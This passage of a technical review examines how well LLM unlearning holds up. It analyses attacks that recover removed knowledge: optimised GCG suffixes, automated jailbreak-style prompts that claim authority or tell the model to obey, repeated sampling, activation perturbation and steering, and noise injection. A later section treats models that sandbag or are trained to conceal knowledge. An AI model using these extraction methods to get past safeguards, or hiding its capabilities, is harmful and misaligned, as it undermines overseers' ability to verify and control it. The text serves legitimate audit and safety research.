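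Optimised suffixes are strings of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, that a program appends to the question and keeps changing until the model gives the desired reply. The usual method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make that reply more likely, tries some of them and keeps the best. Computing the gradients requires access to the weights, but anyone can type in the finished suffix. A variant, SoftGCG, directly adjusts the suffix's input embeddings, the vectors the model normally looks up for each token. The adjusted vectors need not match any token, so nobody can type them as a prompt. SoftGCG is therefore a white-box test, even though it does not alter the middle layers.

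How much a successful prompt shows depends heavily on what the program optimises for. Chen and colleagues optimise for an agreeable opening, which contains no part of the answer. *BLADE* (2026) optimises for the correct answer itself, using a suffix of 20 tokens. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 20 of them can carry about 340 bits, far more than a name requires. A successful suffix may therefore have supplied the answer instead of uncovering it. Running the same optimisation on a retain model would show how often that happens.

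### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

On 30 November 2026, Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* presented a test of how well unlearning survives strategic prompts. It is based on the paper *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, written with researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 fictional authors and applied six unlearning methods.

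Two of the six methods change only the prompt, not the model's weights. Their forget quality was poor with 40 questions to forget (0.405 and 0.266) and fell to 0.006 and 0.001 with 400. The researchers therefore attacked only the four methods that fine-tune the model: NPO, RMU, a simplified NPO called SimNPO, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. They targeted the 40 questions about two authors.

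A second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the attack prompts and revised those that failed. The prompts were grouped into eight suites. One gave the model being tested a role to play, two claimed authority or imitated system instructions, four rephrased the question (directly, as a hypothetical, as multiple choice, or with structured reasoning), and one asked the model to complete a passage. Each method was tested on 320 combinations of question and suite.

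| Method | Forget quality | Average attack success | Multiple choice | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – | – |

SimNPO looked almost indistinguishable from the retain model by forget quality, yet the attacks succeeded nearly as often as they did without unlearning. Disguising the requests made little difference, since direct requests for the answer succeeded 77.5 to 82.5 percent of the time. The two measures can give different results because forget quality compares only probabilities, while attack success is measured on the text the model writes. With 40 questions, the statistical test behind forget quality also has little power to detect a moderate difference.

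How bad the result is depends on how success is defined. A judge model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed. The success rate is the share of replies that scored above 0.2 and so counted as leaks, meaning the judge estimated that they revealed more than about a fifth of the answer.

One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In one of the other three, the model falsely said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they are a florist and a game developer. The judge gave this reply 0.739. The sentence repeats 11 of the reference answer's 14 words in the right order, which would give it a ROUGE score of 0.79. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores correlated with ROUGE at 0.924. The paper takes this as support for the judge, but it could equally mean that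 the judge, like ROUGE, gives high scores to wrong answers that repeat the reference answer's wording. The judge also made the opposite error, giving one correct disclosure a score of 0.190, so it didn't count.

The paper's most serious gap is that it reports no attack score for a retain model. Its main example of a leak is the SimNPO model's statement that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the surname. Other replies are much harder to explain as guesses. The NPO model reproduced word for word a sentence about how another author's parents, one with artistic skills and the other with sociological expertise, had shaped his writing. The study therefore shows that knowledge survived, but not how much, because we don't know how far above zero the attacks would have scored on a retain model, which had never seen these authors.

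*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with a stricter judge, gives some idea of how much the rule for counting leaks matters. It developed the kind of automated search that the Microsoft study follows, in which a model rewrites the most promising prompts over several rounds. Its judge treats replies that score around 0.8 as not leaked. On 400 TOFU questions and a model with about 1 billion weights, the search recovered 60 percent of the answers from SimNPO but only 16.5 percent from RMU, the method that leaked most in the Microsoft study. Different models and forget sets must explain part of this gap, but success rates from the two studies are clearly not on the same scale.

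The Microsoft study also put the 40 questions to the models in seven other languages. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95 percent) counted as leaks, which here meant a ROUGE score above 0.3. German had the highest rate at 10 percent, and Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would share no words with them, so these zeros are weak evidence that nothing leaked. The paper cautions against comparing the 2.95 percent directly with the attack results.

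### Sampling many answers

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token and so gives the same reply each time. Commercial services usually sample each token from the model's probabilities instead. An answer with a 1 percent chance of appearing in any one reply has a $1 - 0.99^{128}$, or about 72 percent, chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies.

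Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a measure. If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ independent replies to one question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right],$$

the expected score of the most revealing reply. To estimate it for yes-or-no scores, they draw $n = 200$ replies and count the $c$ that leak. The chance that a random selection of $k$ of them includes a leak is

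$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Using all 200 replies makes the estimate less noisy than simply drawing $k$ of them once and taking the worst.

They scored a reply as a leak if a language-inference model judged that it implied the reference answer. These are some of their results on TOFU, averaged over questions:

| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
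| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retain model | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE (their method) | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one reply to 0.745 with 128, but the retain model also climbs to 0.622, because a fluent model guesses many answers given enough attempts. Residual knowledge is therefore measured by the difference between the two. Sampling more replies does help reveal it, as NPO's lead over the retain model grows from 0.037 with one reply to 0.111 with 16. After that the lead hardly widens, reaching 0.123 with 128.

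Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget. If the retain model is the standard, this conclusion is fair for NPO and gradient difference (gradient ascent with a term to protect the retain set), but not for BLUR-NPO, a refinement of NPO that leaks less than the retain model at every number of replies. RULE leaks too little. It avoids even the lucky guesses that a model never trained on the authors would make, so a user could tell the two apart.

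Individual questions can be more informative than averages. One TOFU question gives an author's birthplace and date of birth and asks for the name. With sampling that allowed unlikely tokens, the NPO model named the right author, Moshe Ben-David, in at least one of 128 replies. The retain model's most revealing reply was "Amos Golan". When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the most likely tokens, the NPO model also answered "Amos Golan". An audit should therefore use both the sampling settings that real users will have and looser ones.

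Varying the prompt recovers answers that repeated sampling misses. Testing one refusal-based unlearning method, Rybak and colleagues recovered none of the 400 TOFU answers with plain questions, 4.75 percent by drawing 1,000 replies without adapting the prompt, and 22 percent with their prompt search.

### Recoveries that may not be memories

The prompt writer in that search sees the correct answer, with an instruction not to reveal it. This makes some successes hard to interpret. In one published example, the evolved question names the city where the author grew up, which was part of the answer. (The model had already given the city in reply to the plain question, but the judge had missed it.)

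Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. On 100 WMDP questions, the search raised one method's score from 32 to 93 percent, but it can try up to 4,220 prompts per question and stops as soon as the right option ranks first. If each rewording made a model without the knowledge pick again at random from the four options, 16 attempts would give it a 99 percent chance of picking the right one at least once. Real models are more consistent than that, and the same search reached only 33 percent with SimNPO. Even so, the 93 percent can't be treated as a measure of knowledge until someone runs the same search on a model that lacks that knowledge.

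Reasoning models, which write a thinking trace before their answer, can mislead an auditor in a different way. After unlearning, the answer may omit a fact that the trace still contains, and an auditor may take this difference as proof of a hidden memory. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested that inference on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*.

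They taught the model about 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and trained it to restate the author's biography in its trace. They then applied NPO to the answers only. To audit the model, they gave it the first six tokens of each phrase and checked whether the whole phrase appeared in the answer and in the trace. After unlearning, it appeared in 60 percent of answers, down from 100 percent, and in 83 percent of traces.

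Next, they kept the weights fixed and replaced the trace with a short sentence that did not contain the phrase. The share of correct answers fell from 60 to 37 percent, and to 20 percent with an empty trace, so the answers evidently depended on the trace's content. When they repeated the whole experiment with a different random seed, the gap was again 18 points, but the replacement raised the share of correct answers from 68 to 100 percent.

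For a second model, based on Llama, the sign of the gap depended on the parser, the program that separates trace from answer. NPO had failed on this model, which still gave every phrase. But the model left out the tag that closes the trace in at least 60 percent of its replies. The parser treated these replies as all answer, which produced a gap of −92 points. Treating them as all trace changes the gap to +92.

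Li, Fan and Zhuang conclude that the gap neither proves a hidden memory nor rules one out, and recommend running every such audit a second time with a fixed trace. They suggest that the trace may only be repeating a template that unlearning never changed. That doesn't explain a trace that recites an invented novelist's date of birth and prizes. The prompt contains neither, so the trace must draw on the weights, and a user who can read it has recovered the information. But the size of the gap is a doubtful measure of how much other hidden information the model retains. In 12 of the 14 cases where only the trace contained the phrase, the answer repeated the words of the prompt and stopped. Auditors also use prefilling, in which they write the opening of a reply themselves, to question models trained to keep secrets.

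### When no prompt succeeds

If an auditor tries everything above and the answer never appears, the auditor can draw only a narrow statistical conclusion. When none of 400 plain questions leaks, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.75 percent of questions drawn in the same way would. The bound does not cover other kinds of prompt. The refusal-based method that Rybak and colleagues tested also had no leaks in 400 questions, but their search then found prompts that drew out the answers to 88 of them. Similarly, Jang and colleagues would have had far less reason to doubt ELM if they had not tried Hindi.

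A failed search is stronger evidence if the same search succeeds on the full model. In the Microsoft study, the attacks missed one answer in eight even without unlearning. If they had missed half, their failure on an unlearned model would have been weak evidence that unlearning had worked. When a search works on the full model but fails on the unlearned one, an auditor can reasonably claim that someone with the same access and methods and a similar budget would probably fail too. That may be the most important claim for a company that offers its model only through a chat window, but it matters much less if anyone can download the weights.

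When an unlearned model fails to answer correctly, the auditor doesn't know why. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may be too damaged to express it. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the WMDP accuracy of a model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26 percent however many replies they sampled, which looks like perfect forgetting. The model wrote gibberish when asked the same questions without options, and it chose "I don't know" more than 90 percent of the time when that was added as a fifth option.

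Jang and colleagues found a milder case in the RMU model. Only 40 percent of its replies were in the required format of a single letter, and about 40 percent of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored the other 60 percent as guesses, at 25 percent accuracy, for a total of 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25, or 31 percent. A reader who saw only the total would think the model was barely above chance. Ranking the four letters by their logits avoids the formatting problem, and they found that it gave much the same accuracy as the written replies in most cases. However, this method requires access to the logits, and it still measures only the final output of the computation.

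## Perturbing activations to recover removed answers

When prompts fail to bring out an answer, an auditor with access to the activations can leave the question as it is and change what the model computes from it. Chen and colleagues propose a method of this kind called ActPert, short for activation perturbation. They ran it on the same unlearned models and questions as their prompt tests, so their results allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of audit. (NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper under the shorter title *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?*.)

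### How ActPert works

ActPert uses an idea from research on refusal, in which researchers compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, treat the difference as a "refusal direction", and remove it so that the model refuses less often. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to the name of the unlearning target, which they treat as the sensitive part of the question.

Take the question "Who are Harry Potter's two best friends?" The auditor finds the tokens that make up "Harry Potter" and adds Gaussian noise to their starting vectors, leaving the other tokens alone. Repeating this with fresh noise gives several versions of the question, each with the name blurred differently. The auditor runs the clean question and all the blurred versions through the unlearned model and records the activations at every layer. If $A_k$ is the clean activation at layer $k$, $\hat{A}_k^i$ the activation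 for the $i$-th blurred version and $n_p$ the number of versions, the difference vector is

$$\delta_k = A_k - \frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p} \hat{A}_k^i.$$

The auditor then asks the clean question again and injects $\delta_k$ into the activations each time the model generates a token.

The blurred runs resemble the corrupted run in causal tracing. Causal tracing measures how much the noise degrades the answer, whereas ActPert uses the noise to identify which part of the activation comes from the name. This relies on the assumption that this part is the difference between the clean run and the blurred ones.

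The published algorithm ends by injecting the vector without specifying a scale or a sign, and the sign matters a great deal. Let $\bar{A}_k$ be the average activation over the blurred runs, so that the clean activation is $\bar{A}_k + \delta_k$. Adding the vector gives $\bar{A}_k + 2\delta_k$, which doubles the name's contribution, while subtracting it gives $\bar{A}_k$, the blurred activation. "Injecting" most naturally means adding. But Chen and colleagues also say they want to make the query "effectively insensitive", and the refusal research that inspired them removes its direction, which both suggest subtracting.

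If the auditor adds the vector and the answer returns, the unlearned model was probably responding too weakly to the name. If the auditor subtracts it and the answer returns, the name was probably triggering a block, and making the name less distinct avoided it. Addition is the more likely reading, and the older method described below also adds its vector, but anyone repeating the experiment should try both.

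The paper is also unclear about where the vector is injected. The algorithm computes a vector for every layer and injects each one at its own layer, but the appendix lists only layer 12 for computing the difference. The paper's comparison of layers makes sense only if the vector comes from a single layer, and it could then be injected at that layer alone or at every layer.

There is a further difficulty, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. The noise is as likely to push in one direction as in the opposite one, so averaging over many blurred versions cancels most of its effect. For weak noise of strength $\gamma$, the formula above reduces to

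$$\delta_k \approx -\gamma J_k \bar{\Delta} - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 c_k.$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average of the random vectors that the auditor drew, $J_k$ describes how layer $k$ responds to a small change in the name's starting vectors, and $c_k$ collects the effects that do not cancel. The first term is random, and its length falls only with the square root of the number of blurred versions. The second term is systematic but depends on the square of the noise strength, so it is tiny when the noise is weak. An auditor who uses weak noise and few versions would therefore inject something close to a random vector. Stronger noise, which hides the name, would produce a real contrast between the name and its absence.

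It is hard to tell which case applies to ActPert. Chen and colleagues set the noise strength to 0.01, which gives the noise a length of about 0.64 in a model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates. They give no value for $n_p$, and they do not compare the noise's length with that of the name's own vectors, a comparison Meng and colleagues made in causal tracing.

### The choice of layer and noise

Chen and colleagues tried the intervention at six of the 32 layers in four unlearned versions of Llama-2-7B. The models had learned about TOFU's fictional authors and then unlearned two of them (the first three rows) or ten (the last row). All scores are ROUGE, and the first column of scores is for the unlearned model without the intervention.

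| Unlearning method | Unaided | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.503 | 0.394 | 0.435 | 0.590 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.543 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL term | 0.503 | 0.426 | 0.461 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| Gradient difference | 0.525 | 0.412 | 0.446 | 0.568 | 0.541 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Refusal training | 0.212 | 0.184 | 0.197 | 0.253 | 0.237 | 0.268 | 0.226 |

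The KL term keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the full model. Injecting at layer 6 or 9 lowered every score. Injecting at layer 12 raised every score and worked best for three of the four models, while layer 18 worked best for the refusal-trained model. The average change across the four models was −0.08 at layer 6, +0.05 at layer 12 and +0.01 at layer 21. According to Chen and colleagues, injecting at a shallow layer can make the model output random characters.

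They also varied the noise from 0.002 to 0.04. The average gain was 0.03 at 0.002 and about 0.05 at both 0.005 and 0.01. At 0.02 all four scores fell below those without noise, and at 0.04 the gradient ascent model dropped from 0.503 to 0.302. The usable range is therefore narrow, and a setting that works on one model could severely degrade another whose starting vectors have a different length.

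### ActPert and prompts on the same models

The clearest comparison comes from RWKU, the benchmark of famous people. The table shows how Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored after unlearning 30 people. Chen and colleagues tested it on questions about ten people, on which the original model scored 0.794.

| Unlearning method | Unaided | ActPert | Best rival | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.538 | 0.437 | SoftGCG |
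| NPO | 0.869 | 0.941 | 0.861 | Instruction to obey |
| Refusal training | 0.456 | 0.525 | 0.805 | Instruction to obey |
| DPO | 0.588 | 0.488 | 0.673 | Related examples |

ActPert nearly doubled the score of the gradient ascent model. SoftGCG came closest to matching it there but also needs white-box access, and the best prompt a user could type reached only 0.405. With refusal training, however, a sentence telling the model to obey recovered far more than ActPert did. On the DPO model, ActPert made the score worse.

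Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 10 and 20 people. Across the three group sizes, ActPert beat every prompt test on all six models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but on only one of the three refusal-trained models and none of the three DPO models.

Prompts worked better than ActPert on the Harry Potter model. The instruction to obey scored 0.779, related examples 0.770 and SoftGCG 0.713, compared with 0.650 for ActPert. When asked who the headmaster of Hogwarts was, the unlearned model replied that no such character existed. Under ActPert, its reply began "(a.) Albus Dumbledore", like an answer to a multiple-choice question. But even without an intervention, the model described Dumbledore as the headmaster when asked who he was.

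On TOFU, neither approach recovered much. The full model scored about 0.73. On the six models that had unlearned 10 or 20 authors, ActPert changed the scores by −0.003 to +0.041, and no prompt test raised any score above 0.341. Chen and colleagues suggest that unlearning works better on TOFU because it can train on the same text that taught the model these facts, which is rarely possible for facts from the original training.

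### Why the best method might vary

Chen and colleagues do not test why ActPert does better after some unlearning methods than others. One plausible explanation is that the methods block the answer in different ways.

A refusal-trained model has learned to decline certain requests. An instruction to obey changes the request, so it acts directly on what the model learned. ActPert's vector instead makes the name more prominent, which may do little to stop the refusal. DPO associates the name with an invented answer, so making the name more prominent could bring out that answer along with the true one, or in place of it.

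Gradient ascent doesn't give the model a replacement answer to learn, but it can damage the model. After unlearning ten TOFU authors with gradient ascent, a model answered a question about one author's father with a string of Ts. A model damaged like this may perform worse on longer prompts. On the gradient ascent model that had unlearned 30 people, adding related examples lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.024, and adding the instruction to obey lowered it to 0.157. ActPert leaves the prompt unchanged, which may explain much of its advantage.

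This explanation is an inference, and the results for the second model in the RWKU test, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, don't support it. There, ActPert beat every rival and the unaided model in one of three cases each for gradient ascent and NPO, and in two of three each for DPO and refusal training, nearly the opposite pattern. However, all 12 unlearned versions of Phi-3-mini scored higher without an audit (0.695 to 0.774) than the original model (0.629). Judged by this score, unlearning had removed nothing, so an audit had nothing to recover.

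### How much of the gain is recovery

The same problem affects most of ActPert's successes on Llama-3. The NPO model already scored 0.869 unaided, well above the original model's 0.794, so its 0.941 with ActPert is less impressive than it looks. Five of the seven Llama-3 models on which ActPert beat every rival had unaided scores above the original model's. The other two, both unlearned with gradient ascent, had unaided scores below it. ActPert raised one from 0.661 to 0.741 and the other from 0.274 to 0.538.

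A model can score above the original because this version of ROUGE does not penalise extra words. Unlearning or an injected vector could raise the score by lengthening the model's replies. This would explain why a model scores higher after unlearning than before, but it is a guess, because Chen and colleagues do not report reply lengths.

The Harry Potter questions raise a similar doubt. Chen and colleagues kept only the 35 questions that one of the two models, original or unlearned, answered correctly and the other did not. The original model scored 0.973 on these, so the unlearned model should have been wrong on nearly all of them, yet it scored 0.568. Either they filtered and scored the answers under different conditions, or wrong answers still got fairly high ROUGE scores.

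The TOFU gains are too small to be strong evidence. The test for models that had unlearned two authors has only 16 questions, so the rise from 0.503 to 0.590 after gradient ascent equals about 1.4 full answers, and the rise from 0.503 to 0.526 equals less than half an answer. Three of the four models in the layer comparison share these 16 questions, so their agreement on layer 12 is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate tests would be.

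Those questions were also used both to choose ActPert's settings and to test it. Chen and colleagues report comparisons of layers and noise strengths only for TOFU, and their main TOFU results repeat the scores from those comparisons for layer 12 and noise of 0.01. Choosing a setting on the test questions favours ActPert over prompts that had no such tuning. The bias is probably modest, since they used one setting throughout, and choosing one for each model would have given ActPert better scores. The RWKU results don't have this problem if they used the settings chosen on TOFU.

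Much of ActPert's lead disappears when the model samples its answers. Chen and colleagues drew 50 replies per question at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and averaged their scores:

| Model | Unaided | ActPert | Best prompt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, gradient ascent | 0.214 | 0.252 | 0.151 |
| Llama-3, NPO | 0.729 | 0.756 | 0.715 |
| Llama-3, refusal training | 0.441 | 0.642 | 0.637 |
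| Llama-3, DPO | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.499 |
| Harry Potter model | 0.434 | 0.505 | 0.545 |

With sampling instead of greedy decoding, ActPert's gain on the Llama-3 model that had unlearned 30 people by gradient ascent shrank from 0.264 to 0.038, and it vanished on the models that had unlearned 10 or 20. This test left out the optimised suffixes. On the model that had unlearned 30 people by refusal training, ActPert did about as well as the instruction to obey, which had done much better under greedy decoding. When a refusal is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, greedy decoding still picks it but sampling often doesn't, so how the attacks rank depends on the decoding method as well as on the unlearning method.

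Sampling alone also worked well as an audit. The best of 50 unaided replies from the Harry Potter model scored 0.944 on average, compared with 0.913 under ActPert. For the gradient ascent model, the best unaided reply scored 0.566, slightly more than ActPert's single greedy reply. Some of these high scores must be lucky guesses, but an auditor should try repeated sampling before concluding that an answer can be recovered only by perturbing the activations.

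The most important test that Chen and colleagues do not report is injecting a random vector of the same length as $\delta_k$ at the same place. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from the name's direction and how much from disturbing layer 12 in any direction. The comparison matters more than usual because $\delta_k$ may itself be largely random when the noise is weak.

### Steering with a replaced name

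Before ActPert, Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024) used a similar difference vector in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, but they replaced the name with other names instead of blurring it. Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to push its output in a particular direction. For each question, they had GPT-4 suggest 5 to 25 substitutes for names, places and other telling terms, averaged the activations over the anonymised questions, and subtracted that average from the activation for the real question. They doubled the result and added it back just before the final layer, only while the model generated its first token. By the algebra above, this triples the part of the activation that is specific to the name.

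When a name is replaced, the altered question is still an ordinary sentence that the model can process normally. Zhang and Nanda found the same advantage in causal tracing. Replacing names also takes more work, because someone has to find suitable substitutes.

Seyitoğlu and colleagues tested the Harry Potter model on 62 questions, sampling 2,000 replies to each. They assumed that an attacker would trust the most frequent words, and used the AUC to measure how well word frequency separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering. Steering made the right answer more frequent on many questions and slightly less frequent on a few.

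The method also failed on 40 TOFU questions, where steering left the right answer as frequent as before or made it rarer in almost every case. In GPT-2 XL, after ROME had overwritten individual facts, steering made the model less confident in the false replacement but did not restore the original fact. When the right answer did rank highly, as for the mother tongue of Go Hyeon-jeong, the name alone was enough to suggest it.

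Seyitoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the topic. A model can recall Harry Potter's best friend through many associations, such as the school, the adventures and years of fan discussion, whereas its knowledge of a TOFU author's birthplace may depend on a single sentence. Strengthening the name helps only if the model still links the name to related information. This explanation also fits the ActPert results, which show some recovery on Harry Potter and little on TOFU, but neither paper varies the breadth of a topic while keeping the model and unlearning method the same.

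In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) computed these difference vectors for 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU authors, in ten models that had never seen TOFU. In Llama-2-7B, the average cosine similarity between two vectors was 0.183 for Harry Potter and 0.048 for TOFU, and similarity was also higher for Harry Potter in eight of the ten models overall. Peleg and colleagues conclude that knowledge gives the vectors a common direction. But the Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions concern many unrelated authors, so the TOFU vectors might point in different directions even in a model that knew every author well.

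### Steering after different unlearning methods

Peleg and colleagues also repeated the steering attack on three models and three topics, using five main unlearning methods. For each of 25 questions, they drew 500 replies with steering and 500 without, and recorded how often the most frequent word of the right answer appeared. They then used AUC to compare the steered and unsteered scores, so 0.5 means steering made no difference. Unlike the AUC in the 2024 study, their AUC does not show whether the model's leading answer was right.

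After gradient ascent, steering recovered nothing, and the frequency score was zero in all nine combinations of model and topic. After NPO, the AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.93. ActPert did succeed after gradient ascent, but the model it was used on still had a score of 0.274, while Peleg and colleagues had trained theirs down to zero on the forget set.

On Harry Potter, steering gave the NPO model an AUC of 0.93, but this success is less convincing than it looks because the model's ROUGE score gives no sign that it had forgotten anything. It scored 0.112 before steering, while the untouched Llama-3 model scored 0.062, which would already have met the paper's threshold for successful forgetting, a score below 0.10. DPO did reduce the ROUGE score, to zero. Steering the DPO model gave an AUC of 0.72. The right words became more common than before but were still rare, with a frequency score of only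 0.076, against 0.437 for the untouched model under the same steering.

Peleg and colleagues tried prompts on the same models. Including five related examples in the prompt improved accuracy by at most two questions out of 25. GCG suffixes often succeeded after NPO, but the test had only five questions. GCG also failed on all five in every untouched model, even though those models presumably knew the answers. These results therefore can't show whether steering recovers more knowledge than a well-made prompt.

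### A vector taken from unlearning itself

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, had much more success on TOFU by comparing two models on the same question, rather than one model on two versions of a question. The resulting vector describes how unlearning changes the activations, so removing it might undo the suppression for questions on any topic.

They first translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all the authors. One copy unlearned the real forget set by DPO, here with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. A second, auxiliary copy unlearned a different group of authors. The experimenters ran the full model and the auxiliary copy on questions about that second group and averaged the differences between their hidden states at the last token. If $g_\ell$ is the average difference at layer $\ell$, scaled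 to length 1, the intervention on the first copy is

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell - \alpha\,\|h_\ell\|\,g_\ell.$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the size of the change relative to the hidden state, which avoids the scaling problem that a fixed amount of noise would cause. Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for English and Chinese questions and 0.8 for the other languages, and applied the change over three consecutive layers.

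On English questions, unlearning had reduced the share of answers that matched the reference in meaning from 93 percent to about 3 percent. Steering in the middle and later layers recovered more than half of the loss. On Gemma2-9B, stronger steering over a wider span of layers recovered about 90 percent. Steering also worked on Gemma models unlearned with other methods, where the best recovery scores on English questions were 56 percent for gradient ascent and 69 percent for NPO.

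The vector is very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, because the experimenters computed it without using the forgotten authors. A vector computed from Chinese questions also recovered answers in English and the other languages, so the vector is unlikely to have simply carried useful English words.

This result shows that at least some models retain TOFU facts that a well-chosen vector can bring out. An auditor should therefore allow that the knowledge may still be there when a vector based on the name fails, as ActPert's did on TOFU. The comparison with ActPert is not exact, because the models and unlearning methods differ.

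The method, however, needs both the full model and the means to unlearn a second group of authors. A developer checking its own work has both. An attacker with the full model would not need the method, because they could ask that model the question directly. Seyitoğlu and colleagues' method and ActPert need only the unlearned model, so their successes are better evidence of what someone could extract from published weights.

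Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of layers using the forget set itself, and describe the result as an upper limit on what an attacker with ideal settings could recover. They also replaced each vector with a random one of the same length, a test that is missing for ActPert. The random vectors recovered much less, and less consistently, so the direction mattered. They still recovered something, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to large random changes partly overwhelming the suppression.

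## Adding random noise to models that withhold what they know

The random vectors that Xiang and colleagues used as a control recovered some forgotten answers, so random noise might work as an audit by itself. The audit would be simple, because the auditor wouldn't need a name to blur, a second model or any idea of what the model is withholding. Researchers call this fuzzing, after the software-testing method of feeding a program many random variations of its input, but they vary the model's activations or weights instead.

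Most of the experiments use models trained or instructed to withhold information. Unlearned models differ from these in ways that matter for the result.

### Why noise might loosen a secret

A model usually learns to withhold knowledge late and from little data, after long training has given it most of what it knows. If the withholding is only a shallow behaviour added on top of that knowledge, noise may disrupt it before damaging the knowledge itself. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) assume that noise will almost never substantially improve a model that is already performing as well as it can, but will sometimes improve one that is holding back, by disrupting the mechanism that makes it do so.

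A reader commenting on *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, a 2025 post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, suggested that deceiving someone may take more complex computation than telling the truth. If so, anything that impairs complex behaviour, including noise, should make a model more truthful. But the reader also noted that a more capable model might go on deceiving under noise, and that on a hard task the model might lose the ability to do the task before it stopped deceiving.

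*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which examines why fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, gives some evidence that a late step controls disclosure. The logit lens showed that the signal for refusing still rose through the middle and late layers after this training, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. The weight changes most specific to safety were in the final layers. This fits the idea of a thin layer, but fine-tuning had pushed the weights in a particular direction, which random noise does not do.

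### Looking for the window

If the hypothesis is correct, the model should disclose what it knows more often at some intermediate level of noise. With very weak noise it still withholds the information, and with very strong noise it produces gibberish.

A simplified calculation shows what the height of that rise can mean. Let $k(\sigma)$ be the chance that the knowledge survives noise of strength $\sigma$, and $c(\sigma)$ the chance that the concealment survives. If the two fail independently, the chance of disclosure is

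$$D(\sigma) = k(\sigma)\,\bigl(1 - c(\sigma)\bigr).$$

If the knowledge and the concealment fail independently, then at a noise strength where the knowledge survives 90 percent of the time and the concealment 40 percent, the model discloses the secret in 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, of attempts. If both are equally fragile, disclosure still rises and then falls as the noise increases, but it never exceeds 25 percent. If they always fail together, the model never discloses the secret. A modest peak in disclosure therefore doesn't show that the concealment was more fragile than the knowledge.

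To find the noise strengths that help, an auditor has to try many strengths and several random draws at each, because one draw may help when another doesn't. Tice and colleagues tested strengths from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, with five draws at each, which requires about 500 benchmark runs per model. The best strength also varies between models. When they instructed two models to fail the same general-knowledge test, the best strength was 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B.

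The auditor should also track accuracy on unrelated questions to see where the model starts to break down. They should choose the layer and noise strength using different questions from those used for the final result. Sampling at a high temperature is a useful comparison because it also makes replies more random but doesn't require access to the model's internals.

### Three families of secret-keeping models

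The most direct comparison of noise with other methods comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they have it:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word does not appear in its training data, so the model has to infer it from example hints.
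- The second receives an instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by replying as a telegram, but will not reveal what it says.
- The third gives advice suited to a user of one gender and denies knowing the user's gender.

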